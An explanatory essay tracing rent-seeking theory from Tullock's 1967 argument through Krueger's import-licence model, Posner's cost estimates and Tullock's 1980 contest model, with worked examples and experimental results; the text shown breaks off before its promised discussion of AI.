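# The origins of rent-seeking theory in Tullock, Krueger and Posner, and why debates about AI adopted it

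## Tullock's 1967 argument that the profits of monopoly are also a social cost

Rent-seeking is spending resources to win or keep a privileged income, typically one that a government creates, rather than to produce something. A steelmaker is rent-seeking when it hires lobbyists to obtain a tariff on foreign steel, but not when it builds a cheaper furnace. According to economic theory, such spending is a cost to society and can exceed the harm that economists had traditionally attributed to monopolies and trade barriers. Gordon Tullock set out the central argument in 1967. Anne Krueger named the practice in 1974, Richard Posner tried to measure its cost in American industries in 1975, and Tullock added a mathematical model of contests between rivals in 1980. Writers on artificial intelligence later borrowed parts of this work for arguments about lobbying, licensing and races between developers.

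The "rent" in "rent-seeking" is economic rent, which has little to do with landlords and means income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. If a taxi driver would stay in the trade for $40,000 a year, and a cap on the number of licences raises the driver's earnings to $60,000, then $20,000 of that income is rent. David Henderson, in Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, defines rent for producers as what they receive minus the least for which they would have been willing to produce. Rents also arise without help from government, and economists do not object to all of them. In *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), a collection of essays edited by Charles Rowley, Tullock called the temporary extra profits of a successful innovator "good rents".

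### The triangle and the rectangle

Suppose demand for a product follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units buyers take at that price, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competition drives the price down to 20, and buyers take 80 units. A monopolist earns more by selling fewer units. To sell one more unit, it must lower the price on every unit, so the extra revenue from that unit is only 100 − 2Q. The monopolist expands output until this extra revenue equals the cost of 20, which happens at 40 units and a price of 60.

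Buyers of those 40 units now pay 40 more for each than they did under competition, or 1,600 in all. On a graph of price against quantity, this sum is the transfer rectangle. The other 40 units go unsold, although buyers valued them at between 20 and 60 and each would have cost only 20 to make. The lost gain averages 20 a unit, or 800 in all, and forms the deadweight triangle. Economists before Tullock counted the 800 as the social cost of the monopoly. They left out the 1,600 because the monopolist gains all the money that buyers lose.

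| Price | Units sold | Transfer rectangle | Deadweight triangle | Triangle as share of rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 24 | 76 | 304 | 8 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 200 | 17% |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 50% |

Both sides of the triangle grow with the price rise, so its area grows with the square of the rise. Raising the price by 40 instead of 4 makes the triangle a hundred times as large but the rectangle only about five times as large. At a price of 24, a fifth above cost, the triangle equals half of one percent of what buyers would spend under competition. An economist who measured the social cost of monopoly by these triangles was therefore bound to find a very small cost if most monopolists raised prices modestly.

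In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) looked back on the theory of the time and explained that a tariff has the same effects, plus a few others. The tax raises the home price above the world price. Home producers earn more on their sales, and the government collects revenue on the remaining imports. Economists treated both sums as transfers and counted only two triangles as losses, one for the purchases that buyers give up and the other for the resources that move into making at home what foreigners could have supplied more cheaply.

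### The puzzle of the small estimates

The idea of the triangle goes back to Jules Dupuit and Alfred Marshall in the nineteenth century, but according to Rowley, Arnold Harberger was the first to calculate its size for an actual economy, in his 1954 study of American monopoly. Others followed, and in 1966 Harvey Leibenstein collected the results in a table that Tullock reprinted in 2003. In the table, Harberger's estimate of the loss from monopoly is 0.07 percent of national product for the United States in 1929, and David Schwartzman's is 0.01 percent for the United States in 1954. Four of the table's five estimates for tariffs are below 0.2 percent, and the fifth, for Britain, is a maximum of 1 percent.

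Posner's *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), the draft of his 1975 article, gives different figures for the same studies, putting Harberger's loss at no more than 0.1 percent and Schwartzman's at about 0.1 percent. The difference for Harberger looks like rounding, but Posner's figure for Schwartzman is ten times Leibenstein's, so if both were copying the same number, one of them probably got it wrong. The puzzle remains with either figure, since even the larger one is only a thousandth of national product.

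Harberger himself was surprised, and wrote that the economic literature reflected a belief that "monopoly distortions are much greater than they seem in fact to be". Some economists concluded that the belief was wrong and that monopoly hardly mattered. Tullock began from their reaction in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008). He wrote that studies had uniformly found "very small costs for practices that economists normally deplore". He quoted Robert Mundell's 1962 warning that unless someone re-examined the tools behind these studies, "someone will inevitably draw the conclusion that economics has ceased to be important". From conversations with graduate students, Tullock judged that younger economists were already losing interest in tariffs and monopolies.

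Leibenstein's own answer was what he called X-efficiency. He argued that a firm under little competitive pressure lets its costs drift up. He drew on Peter Kilby's reports on firms in poor countries whose output rose sharply after they took technical advice from the International Labour Office. Those firms had evidently been profitable enough to survive while working inefficiently, and Leibenstein suspected that tariffs had sheltered them. If American monopolists were inefficient in the same way, their profits would look ordinary. Harberger had used above-average profits to identify monopolies and estimate how far they had raised prices, so inefficient monopolists would have lowered his estimate. The real loss would then lie in the firms' inflated costs, which his method could not measure.

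Tullock accepted that sheltered firms recorded low profits, but not that slackness was the reason. Owners can spend their after-tax profits whether or not their firms have competitors, so he argued that owners of sheltered firms would still pursue profit. He proposed that their recorded profits were low because they had spent money to secure their protection from competition. He imagined a firm that could get rid of its competitors by spending $99 and would then earn a monopoly profit of $100. A profit-maximizing owner would spend the money. The graph would then show a monopoly profit of $100, but the accounts would show a profit of only $1, and an economist who read them would conclude that the monopoly was trivial. The other $99 would have gone into labour and materials used only to secure the monopoly.

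On this view, much or all of the rectangle is a social cost, as the triangle is. In the worked example, if firms spend the full 1,600 to obtain the monopoly, its social cost is 2,400 rather than 800. At the price of 24, the cost is 312 rather than 8, so the correction is proportionally larger for the modest price rises that had looked harmless. Economists now call the profit area the "Tullock rectangle".

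The low profits fit Leibenstein's account as well as Tullock's. Tullock granted in 2003 that Leibenstein's hypothesis was carefully reasoned and consistent with the data, but Posner wrote that X-inefficiency had no firm theoretical basis. The $99 was an illustration, and nobody had yet measured what firms spent on protection. Hillman and Ursprung (2016) point out in *Where are the Rent Seekers?* that Tullock in 1967 simply assumed that rivals use up the whole value of the rent, and that he later came to think there was less rent-seeking than this assumption implied.

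### Theft, locks and lobbyists

Economists already knew that firms spend money, on advertising for instance, to keep competitors out. Tullock was mainly interested in what they spend to get government protection, and he included theft in the article to show that such spending has two sides.

Theft has a social cost even though the stolen money only changes hands. Some people spend their working hours stealing and buy tools for it, when the same hours and materials could have produced something. Owners buy locks and taxpayers fund police to stop them. The reasoning that economists applied to the rectangle leaves out this spending because it starts counting at the moment of the theft. When a thief takes $100 in cash, the thief gains what the victim loses and the country has the same goods as before, so by that reasoning theft costs society nothing. The spending also bears no fixed relation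 to the sum that thieves take, since a town whose locks prevent all theft still has to pay for the locks.

Posner extended Tullock's analogy between monopoly and theft to include the deadweight loss triangle. If a thief carries three radios out of a house and drops one, the broken radio represents the deadweight loss and the other two represent the transfer. The thief's time and the householder's locks are the cost that the older analysis left out.

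Some economists sympathetic to the theory have questioned the claim about locks. A writer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, saw nothing obviously wasteful in householders taking sensible precautions, which cost far less than a police guard at every door. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, argued more generally that a lock is wasteful only to the extent that a feasible reform would free the resources for a better use, and he suspected that little could be recovered. This objection does not refute Tullock's point about transfers, because a world without thieves would be richer by the price of the locks, but it weakens any inference from the size of the cost to the size of the gain a reformer could deliver.

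The same reasoning applies to a tariff. Donald Boudreaux, in FEE's *Lobbying Is a Waste of Valuable Resources* (2017), imagined American tyre makers who expect a tax on foreign tyres to raise their profits by $200 million. To get it, they will pay for offices, vehicles, fuel and, above all, the time of capable people. The lobbyists' fees are income to the lobbyists, so the social loss is whatever those people and buildings would otherwise have produced. The trade economists Findlay and Wellisz drew attention to the groups a tariff would hurt, which use up resources of their own in opposing it. If the opponents win, there is no tariff and no deadweight-loss triangle, but the resources both sides used in campaigning are still lost.

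Buyers often have more at stake than the firm that seeks the privilege. In the worked example, the monopolist stands to gain 1,600, while buyers stand to lose 2,400, the rectangle and the triangle together. Tullock and James Buchanan, his colleague and frequent co-author, nevertheless argued in 1968 that consumers would not usually outspend monopolists, and gave reasons why consumers tend to lose the fight to abolish an existing monopoly.

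The idea that the prospect of monopoly profit attracts resources predates Tullock. Posner traced it to Arnold Plant, who in 1934 had criticized patents for drawing more resources into invention than into activities that earned only a competitive return. Patents are an awkward case for the theory because a patent race ends with an invention. In an essay in *The Rent-Seeking Society*, Tullock imagined three companies pursuing a patent worth $1 million. The winner spends $1 million on research and each loser spends $800,000, largely on solving problems that the winner also solved. Alternatively, each company might decide that it had only one chance in three and wait until progress elsewhere made the research cheaper. Competition would then make invention too slow instead of too expensive. Tullock conceded that such races resemble rent-seeking, but he declined to class competitive research or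 advertising with it. He wanted to keep the term for efforts to obtain government privileges that leave society poorer.

### Publication and early neglect

Tullock recalled 36 years later how the 1967 article reached print. By his account, he first wrote a short comment on Leibenstein and sent it to the *American Economic Review*, which rejected it as wrong. The referee advised him to remove the part about theft before trying another journal. Tullock kept that part and instead cut the two opening paragraphs about Leibenstein, which turned the comment into an independent article. The *Journal of Political Economy* rejected this version in a letter signed by George Stigler, on the ground that the ideas were already well known. The *Southern Economic Journal* rejected it as wrong. Then the new editor of the *Western Economic Journal*, a recent and little-read periodical, asked Tullock for a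 contribution, accepted the article at once and added "Theft" to its title.

Tullock may not have remembered every detail exactly, since the printed article still quotes Leibenstein in its first paragraph. Stigler's reason, if Tullock reported it fairly, had some merit, given what Plant had written about patents. Tollison judged that earlier authors, including Adam Smith, had described the pursuit of privilege well, but that nobody before Tullock had offered a principle for measuring its cost.

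Tullock knew of no response to the article when it appeared, although an anthology for undergraduates reprinted it in 1969. In *The Cost of Transfers* (1971), he extended the argument to charity, bargaining, theft, war and government redistribution of income, where people can invest in obtaining or preventing a transfer. Rowley, who introduced Tullock's *Virginia Political Economy* (2004), summarized him as claiming that lobbying is endemic in the welfare state, and that perhaps 95 percent of its transfers are involuntary and exist because of pressure from the middle class. Tullock later took a milder view of pensions, the largest such programme. In 2003 he wrote that they mostly move money from the young to the old, and that the total social cost is comparatively small because the young expect to grow old themselves.

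Oliver Williamson rejected Tullock's 1971 article for the *Bell Journal of Economics* as unimportant, though he did not dispute the analysis. It came out in the Swiss journal *Kyklos*, which few Americans read. The New Zealand Initiative's *The father of public choice* reports that 3,280 works cite the 1967 article, more than cite anything in the issue of the *American Economic Review* that had no room for it. In 1974 the same journal published an article by Krueger that Tullock considered "in all essentials, the same theory". Krueger did not cite him, and he assumed that neither she nor the referees had seen his article.

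## Krueger's import licences and Posner's claim that the whole rent is wasted

Krueger came to the subject through foreign trade. In the mid-1960s USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, offered her a choice of Colombia or Turkey to test her ideas on trade policy. She chose Turkey and later went to India. Both governments restricted imports heavily to build up domestic industry. Her teachers in graduate school had told her that corruption hardly mattered because it only moved money from one person to another. In India, makers of car parts showed her their private accounts, and she found a lot of smuggling and false pricing. She told Rajagopalan (2024), in *Anne Krueger Reflects on 50 Years of Rent-Seeking, Trade, and Economic Development*, that she gradually realized people were making a living this way instead of doing something productive.

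Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in her 1974 article *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*. According to the IMF (2023), the *American Economic Review* later counted the article among the 20 most significant it had published in a century. Krueger recalled that she first learned of Tullock's 1967 article in about 1973, when he sent it to her and accused her of stealing his work, which she denied.

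### Three ways to compete for a licence

Suppose a shop can cover all its costs by selling an imported radio for $30. If a government quota lets in so few radios that buyers bid the price up to $50, a licence to import one radio is worth $20. A $20 tariff would raise the price just as much, but the government would collect the $20 that goes to the licence holder under a quota. Krueger described three ways firms compete for licences, depending on how officials hand them out.

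Many governments allotted licences to import materials and parts in proportion to the capacity of each firm's factory. A firm with idle machines might then build another plant, because more capacity brought a bigger share of the licences. If every firm did so, total imports would stay the same and the country would have more idle factories.

For consumer goods, officials often divided the permitted imports among all the wholesalers who applied. Because the licences were valuable and anyone could become a wholesaler, small importers kept entering until each earned only an ordinary return. Each handled too few goods to spread its fixed costs, so fewer, larger firms could have distributed the same imports with less labour and fewer premises.

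Where officials decided case by case, firms spent money to influence them. They sent people to the capital or moved their offices there. Some hired officials' relatives, promised officials jobs after retirement or paid bribes.

Krueger argued that bribes cause waste, even though the official gains what the importer pays, because they make government posts more attractive and people then compete for the posts. They take degrees that they need only to qualify, or stay unemployed while they apply. Her argument requires only that the prospect of large gains attracts more applicants than there are posts, not that every official is corrupt. The gains could be very large. In a 2025 interview that Econlib excerpted, Krueger remembered a dinner in Delhi at which one guest admitted to taking 12 million rupees, then about $1.6 million, for his three daughters' dowries. How much of a bribe is wasted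 depends on how people get the job. If posts were inherited, nobody would study or queue for them, and the bribe would remain a transfer.

Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* recounts that Turkish exporters shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect export subsidies. Schemes like this involved no contest for a limited number of licences. Jagdish Bhagwati, an economist who ran a research project on trade with Krueger, later proposed the broader category of "directly unproductive profit-seeking" for activities that bring in income without producing goods or services. It includes lobbying for a tariff, smuggling to evade one, and competing for licences.

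### How many people enter

Krueger built a small model to find out how much such competition costs. A country grows food, exports some of it and buys imported consumer goods with the proceeds. Labour is the only input that can move between uses. People either farm or work in distribution, exporting food and importing goods, and each unit of imports needs a fixed number of distribution workers. Under free trade, people move between the two occupations until both pay the same. A quota reduces imports and raises the price distributors can charge, so distribution now pays better than farming.

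People on farms would like to switch, but they cannot add to imports because the quota fixes the amount. They enter anyway in the hope of getting a licence. Krueger assumed that they keep coming until average pay among everyone in distribution and rent-seeking has fallen to the farm wage:

farm wage = (distribution price × imports) ÷ (distribution workers + rent-seekers)

Suppose the farm wage is 1, the quota allows 100 imports and each import needs one worker. If distributors can charge 1.5 per import, they take in 150. That is enough to pay 150 people the farm wage, although the work needs only 100, so 50 extra people leave farming to become distributors. The rent on each licence is 0.5, the price of 1.5 minus the labour cost of 1, so the total rent is 50. The 50 extra people would have produced 50 units of food on the farms. This loss equals the total rent because each extra distributor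 gives up one farm wage of output and absorbs one farm wage of rent.

The result is the same whether 50 of the 150 people do nothing but chase licences or all 150 spend a third of their time on it. Krueger thought that most people who split their time this way did not see themselves as rent-seekers.

The exact match depends on two conditions. First, people must care only about average pay, as Krueger assumed, so a two-in-three chance of earning 1.5 attracts them as much as a certain wage of 1. If people disliked the risk, fewer would enter and part of the rent would remain as income. Second, the farm wage must stay at 1 however many people farm. If land is scarce and each returning worker adds less than the one before, the rent overstates the food the country could regain.

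A tariff that held imports to the same 100 units would leave distributors earning the farm wage and send the 50 to the government, so nobody would gain by leaving the farm. The country would have the same imports and 50 more units of food. Krueger concluded that a quota with competition for licences always costs more than the equivalent tariff, by the cost of the rent-seeking. Economists had treated the two as equivalent except for who received the money.

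Krueger's comparison takes the tariff as given and leaves out any lobbying to obtain it, which was Tullock's subject. Econlib gives a reason to expect less waste from lobbying for a tariff than from competing for licences. A tariff helps every producer in an industry, so each firm is tempted to let the others pay for the campaign, whereas a licence benefits only the firm that gets it.

Competition for licences changes other familiar conclusions. Economists had held that a tariff does little harm when buyers hardly reduce their purchases as the price rises. Under a quota, such buyers bid the price up further and make the licences more valuable, so more people compete for them. Banning an import may even do less harm than a quota, because a ban leaves no licences to pursue.

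### What the licences were worth

To judge whether the sums mattered, Krueger estimated the value of rents in India in 1964 from government reports and other published sources.

| Source of rent in India, 1964 | Million rupees | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Import licences | 10,271 | 75 percent of the value of imports |
| Controlled goods such as steel, cement and food | 3,000 | The lower of two published figures |
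| Railways | 602 | Commissions on purchases and unofficial loading fees |
| Rationed bank credit | 407 | A bank rate of 6 percent against an assumed market rate of at least 8 |
| Public investment | 365 | Losses of 5 percent of annual investment |
| Total | 14,645 | 7.3 percent of national income |

Krueger's figure for import licences was deliberately low. The Santhanam Committee, an official inquiry into corruption, had valued the licences at 100 to 500 percent of their face value. Using even the bottom of that range would have raised her total to about 9 percent of national income. She also left out licences to invest, because she had no sound basis for valuing them.

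Krueger had 1968 prices for a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of Turkey's imports. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and landing charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed wholesalers a markup of 50 percent on the landed cost, which left 1,404 million as the value of the licences, more than two and a half times what the goods had cost on arrival. Imports were 6 percent of national income, so if the sample was typical, import licences alone were worth about 15 percent of gross national product (GNP). If wholesalers had needed a markup of 100 percent to cover their costs, the estimate would be about 7.5 percent.

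These figures are far larger than earlier estimates of the loss from tariffs, most of which were below 0.2 percent. But they measure the value of the licences, which equals the waste only if competition used up all of that value. Krueger stated this condition. She thought it hard, if not impossible, to measure how competitive rent-seeking was, and argued instead that it would be surprising if nobody competed for rents this large. As Henderson notes, she did not try to estimate what share of the rents people used up.

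Later writers often dropped the condition. In Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained about articles that credited Krueger with showing that rent-seeking took 7.3 percent of Turkey's income. He pointed out that she had valued import licences, and that their value was only an upper limit on the rent-seeking. He was right about the limit but repeated a mistake about the 7.3 percent figure, which is for India and covers all the rents in her table, not only those from import licences.

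Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, included controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as on trade, and estimated that rent-seeking cost 30 to 45 percent of India's GNP in 1980–81. They too assumed that the waste equalled the value of the rents. Their range is therefore an estimate of how much income depended on government controls, but it is not evidence that people spent that much pursuing it.

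### Posner's two assumptions

Posner started from the claim that the whole rent is wasted, and defended it. In the 1974 draft of his article, he assumed that anyone can compete to become a monopolist, so firms keep spending until the expected profit from the attempt is zero. He also assumed that the costs of competing stay constant as more firms try. Under these two assumptions, the resources used to obtain a monopoly are worth as much as the monopoly itself.

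Posner considered the assumption of free competition reasonable because anyone can apply for a television licence, seek a patent or campaign for a minimum-wage law. He also saw little reason to think that seeking a monopoly requires resources in short supply. If it did, part of the spending would be a transfer. For example, if the only lobbyist with access to the minister charges $1 million but could earn $100,000 doing other work, society loses only the $100,000 of other work. The remaining $900,000 is rent transferred to the lobbyist.

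With these assumptions, an economist who knows the deadweight triangle can work out the full cost of a monopoly. When demand is a straight line, the ratio of the triangle to the transfer rectangle is half the lost sales divided by the remaining sales. This is why the triangle was only 2.6 percent of the rectangle when a price rise cut sales from 80 units to 76. The triangle is therefore only a small part of the total cost when buyers hardly react to the price.

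The social cost can even rise when the triangle shrinks. A monopolist who could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay would lose no sales, so there would be no triangle, and some economists saw little harm in such pricing. Posner replied that it makes the monopoly more valuable and so attracts more spending to obtain it. With the demand from the earlier example, the prize would rise from 1,600 to 3,200, and the total social cost from 2,400 to 3,200.

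In Posner's account, firms waste the whole rent even when they don't know who will win. Suppose ten firms have equal chances of obtaining a monopoly worth $1 million. Each is willing to spend up to $100,000, its expected gain, and together they spend $1 million. The winner's accounts show a large profit because the losers bore nine-tenths of the cost. Posner used this to explain why economists had overlooked the spending, much of which goes into failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications. Like Krueger's equilibrium, the example assumes that firms are indifferent to risk.

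If Posner was right, monopoly does little to enrich shareholders as a group. William Comanor and Robert Smiley had attributed much of the inequality of wealth in America to monopoly profits. Posner objected that firms use up the money consumers lose to monopoly by competing to become monopolists, so shareholders don't get to keep it.

### Regulation and private monopoly

Posner first applied his method to Harberger's study of American manufacturing. Harberger had assumed that monopoly raised prices by about 6 percent and reduced sales by about as much, which makes the deadweight-loss triangle about 3 percent of the monopoly-profit rectangle. Harberger's triangle was 0.1 percent of GNP, so the rectangle was about 3.3 percent and the total cost 3.4 percent, or roughly $40 billion a year at the time. The same method turned Schwartzman's estimate into a total of 1.8 percent. With Leibenstein's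 smaller figure for Schwartzman's triangle, the total would be less than 0.2 percent.

Posner did not believe either result, because both studies had inferred the price rise from recorded profits, which were unreliable evidence if Tullock was right. He therefore looked for studies that measured prices directly, and found them mostly for regulated industries. Several studies of American air fares estimated that regulated fares were, on average, 66 percent above the competitive level. Posner collected similar figures for doctors' services, eyeglasses, milk, trucking and oil, and calculated that the social cost averaged 20.4 percent of revenue across the six industries.

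Industries with such controls produced about 17 percent of GNP. Posner assumed that half their output came from similarly regulated markets, which gave a cost of 1.7 percent of GNP. Manufacturing and mining were larger, at 30 percent of GNP, but American antitrust law forbade their firms to fix prices. He noted that even an elaborate secret cartel among makers of electrical equipment had raised prices by only 8.8 percent. He guessed that prices in the whole sector were about 2 percent above the competitive level, for a cost of 0.6 percent of GNP. The abstract of Posner's 1975 article keeps the main conclusion, that regulation probably costs society more than private monopoly.

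The draft's regulation figures contain an arithmetic error. If fares are 66 percent too high, $66 of every $166 that passengers pay is excess, so the rectangle alone is 40 percent of revenue. Posner put the triangle at half the rectangle, so the total should be 60 percent, but he reported 20 percent, the result of subtracting the triangle instead of adding it. The price increases he listed for his six industries imply rectangles that average 32 percent of revenue. On his other assumptions, regulation would then cost at least 2.7 percent of GNP. The figure for manufacturing barely changes, because the triangle is tiny when prices rise by only 2 percent. Correcting the error strengthens his ranking, but the ranking still depends on his guess about manufacturing prices.

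Cowling and Mueller (1978), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power*, agreed that the pursuit of monopoly is costly but thought economists had underestimated private monopoly. Earlier studies had counted a firm's profits as monopoly profits only when they exceeded the average, so an economy in which every firm had the same monopoly power would show no loss. Cowling and Mueller used the accounts of individual American and British firms and obtained much larger losses than Harberger's followers had.

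Posner conceded that some of the spending benefits customers. When regulators kept air fares high, airlines competed by offering better service until their costs rose to match the fares. Passengers valued the better service, but at less than it cost, since otherwise airlines would have offered it without regulation. *Social costs of monopoly and regulation*, a later case study of the airline industry in the *Southern Economic Journal*, found that Posner's assumption can seriously overestimate the waste, for example when a regulated airline uses its rent to win customers from unregulated rivals. Posner's totals also leave out any benefits of monopoly, such as the lower costs of a large firm. He expected those benefits to be greater in manufacturing, which would widen the gap between his two estimates.

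### Auctions and closed doors

Because the waste comes from the way people compete, a government can reduce it without abolishing the privilege. American regulators awarded television licences through hearings in which each applicant tried to prove that it would serve the public best. Posner favoured an auction. Applicants would stop paying lawyers and witnesses for work that benefited nobody else, and the government could spend the winner's payment on something useful. Auctioning import licences would have the same effect in Krueger's model, where it would work like a tariff. Posner saw that bidders might instead spend as much on rigging the auction as they would otherwise have to pay for the licence, and he relied on heavy penalties to deter them.

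Restricting who may compete also reduces the waste. Krueger calculated that a country would generally have a higher income if one importer held all the licences, since nobody else would spend anything to get them. Posner gave the example of American trade unions that reserved membership for white workers or members' sons. Applicants could not buy those qualifications, so they spent little on seeking membership. Neither economist recommended favouritism. Krueger argued that any government that insists on restrictions faces a dilemma, because it must either favour a few people openly or let many compete and accept the waste. She feared that competition would also do political damage. If people came to believe that the rich had merely won a contest for privileges, they might demand more government intervention, which would create more privileges to compete for.

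## Tullock's 1980 contest model and how much rivals spend

Krueger and Posner assumed that competition uses up the whole value of a rent. *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, a 1980 essay by Tullock, modelled what share competition uses up, which economists call the rate of rent dissipation. The model is a raffle. Each rival buys as many tickets as it likes, and the owner of the one ticket drawn wins the prize. The losers do not get their money back. In a contest for an import licence, the tickets stand for money spent on lobbyists and on offices in the capital.

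A firm that spends $30,000 against a single rival's $10,000 holds three quarters of the tickets, so it has a three-in-four chance of winning. Tullock generalized this by raising each player's effort to a power, R. If a player's own effort is x and there are n players in all, then

chance of winning = xᴿ ÷ (x₁ᴿ + x₂ᴿ + … + xₙᴿ)

Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function. The exponent R measures how decisive a lead in spending is. When R is 1, the contest is a raffle, and a player who spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. When R is 2, the same player is four times as likely to win, and when R is 3, eight times. As R approaches zero, the outcome becomes pure luck, and as R grows without limit, the contest becomes an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid.

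Luck in the contest can represent a politician who may have things to consider other than the bids, or may be unable to compare them exactly, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) explain in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*. It can also represent the chance of discovery in research. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe a result by Baye and Hoppe on firms that run trials to find the best design for a new product. Every trial has the same chance of producing the best design, so a firm that runs a third of the trials wins a third of the time, as in the raffle.

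### What each player spends

Suppose n players compete for a prize worth V to each of them, and none of them minds risk. A player's expected gain is its chance of winning times V, minus what it spends. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. If everyone spends the same amount x, one more dollar raises a player's chance by R(n − 1) ÷ (n²x). Multiplying this by V and setting the result equal to 1 gives the solution:

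each player spends R(n − 1)V ÷ n²

all players together spend R(n − 1)V ÷ n

With two players, a prize of 100 and R equal to 1, each player spends 25. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only its own spending. If one player spent 26, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 51 percent. That would add 0.98 to its expected winnings but cost an extra 1.

| Players | R | Each spends | Total spending | Each player's expected gain |
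|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 75 | 150 | −25 |

Posner's ten firms spent the full $1 million that their monopoly was worth. In Tullock's raffle they would spend $900,000, because each firm stops when another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings, which leaves it an expected gain of $10,000. The difference shrinks as more players enter, and a hundred players would spend 99 percent of the prize. Posner's assumption is therefore a good approximation when anyone can enter the raffle, but a poor one when only two established firms compete, since they would spend only half the rent.

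The solution holds only while R is at most n ÷ (n − 1), which is 2 for two players and about 1.11 for ten. At that limit, total spending equals the prize and each player's expected gain is zero. Above it, the players would lose money on average. In the last row of the table, each pays 75 for an even chance of winning 100. No rational player would accept this, because they could avoid the expected loss by spending nothing.

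### Whether rivals can spend more than the prize

If one of the two players in the last row drops out, the other can win with a tiny bid. But then the first player can profit by coming back. No fixed amount is right for both of them, a difficulty Tullock called the paradox of the liar.

Tullock nevertheless took seriously the possibility that rivals together spend more than the prize is worth, since rent-seeking would then cost society more than the rent. According to Baye and colleagues, he returned to this possibility in several articles between 1980 and 1989, although he acknowledged in 1984 that the result might come from using calculus where it doesn't work. He also suggested changing the game, for example by letting the players take turns or by making them unequal. In *Efficient rents 2*, Higgins, Shughart and Tollison changed the decision to enter. Each potential rival leaves it to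 chance whether to compete, with odds that make entrants break even on average.

Baye and colleagues solved the original game for two players. When R is above 2, each player has to choose its spending at random, as a goalkeeper varies which way to dive. Suppose the prize is $3, R is 3 and the players can bid only whole dollars. In equilibrium, each player bids nothing with probability 1/7, and $1 or $2 with probability 3/7 each. Against a rival who bids this way, each of the three bids has an expected gain of about 21 cents, so a player has no reason to prefer any one. Together the two players spend $2.57 on average, or 86 percent of the prize, whereas the earlier formula would give $4.50.

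Their proof that average spending cannot exceed the prize starts from the fact that a player who bids nothing cannot lose money. In equilibrium, therefore, nobody's expected gain is below zero. The two expected gains add up to the prize minus average total spending, so that difference cannot be negative either. The argument requires only that players work out their chances correctly and that one of them always wins the prize, so it does not depend on Tullock's formula.

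The limit applies to the average, and a single contest can exceed it. In the $3 example, both players bid $2 in 9 cases out of 49, spending $4 in total. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculated that when the highest bidder always wins, total spending exceeds the prize half the time with two players and 44 percent of the time with very many. A study of one notorious lobbying battle could therefore find that the rivals spent more than the privilege was worth, even if average spending in such battles is no more than the prize.

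### Contests in the laboratory

Economists can set the prize and the value of R in a laboratory but not in a legislature. In an early experiment published in 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of people compete for a prize worth $8. At R = 1, the model predicts that each will spend $2, and they spent $2.24 on average. For R = 3, Millner and Pratt took their prediction of $6 each from the formula, but the subjects spent only $3.34. The two economists concluded that the subjects' behaviour did not fit the model.

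Baye and colleagues showed that the prediction was wrong, and that in the correct equilibrium for this experiment each player spends about $3.90 on average. The subjects still spent significantly less than that, but the gap was much smaller. The experiment was also flawed because subjects could add to their spending over a short interval, while in the model both players choose once and at the same time.

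Shogren and Baik (1991), in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, gave subjects a table of the expected payoff from every choice and found that behaviour at R = 1 matched the theory. However, Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, pointed out that only ten pairs had taken part and that each person had faced the same opponent throughout, a setup in which opponents can learn to spend less against each other.

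Potters and colleagues kept the payoff table but paired subjects anew in each of 30 rounds. The subjects, students in Amsterdam, received 15 points a round and could spend them on a prize of 13 points. When the highest bidder always won, average spending was almost exactly the predicted amount, and total spending exceeded the prize in 38 percent of contests, compared with a predicted 39 percent. At R = 1, the most common bid was 3, the equilibrium amount, but many people bid far more. The average bid was 5.05 over the whole experiment and 4.50 in the last ten rounds.

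Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2020), in *That's the ticket*, suspected that part of the excess spending came from how experimenters explain the game. Most instructions give the chance of winning as a ratio. Chowdhury and colleagues compared this with an explicit raffle, in which subjects bought numbered tickets and saw the winning number. They ran both versions with groups of four in Britain and the United States.

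| Experiment | Players | R | Predicted spending, % of prize | Observed spending, % of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millner and Pratt | 2 | 1 | 50 | 56 |
| Millner and Pratt | 2 | 3 | 97.5–100 | 84 |
| Potters and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 46 | 78 |
| Potters and colleagues | 2 | No limit | 92 | 92 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, usual instructions | 4 | 1 | 75 | 129 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, numbered tickets | 4 | 1 | 75 | 102 |

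The tickets removed about half the excess, which suggests that many subjects had misjudged their chances. Even so, the groups spent slightly more than the prize on average, which cannot happen in equilibrium. Chowdhury and colleagues listed 37 papers that report experiments at R = 1, and average bids exceeded the equilibrium in all but two of the treatments. The excess can grow with the number of players. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues from that list, total spending calculated from the reported bids was about 65 percent of the prize with two players, 119 percent with four and 293 percent with nine.

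Models that drop the assumption that players judge their chances correctly can account for some of the overspending seen in laboratory experiments. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) modelled players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. Such players can together spend more than the prize is worth, and more of them enter. But a firm with its own money at stake has better reason to calculate carefully than a student spending an experimenter's points, so the overspending may not carry over to lobbying.

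### When the gap in effort decides

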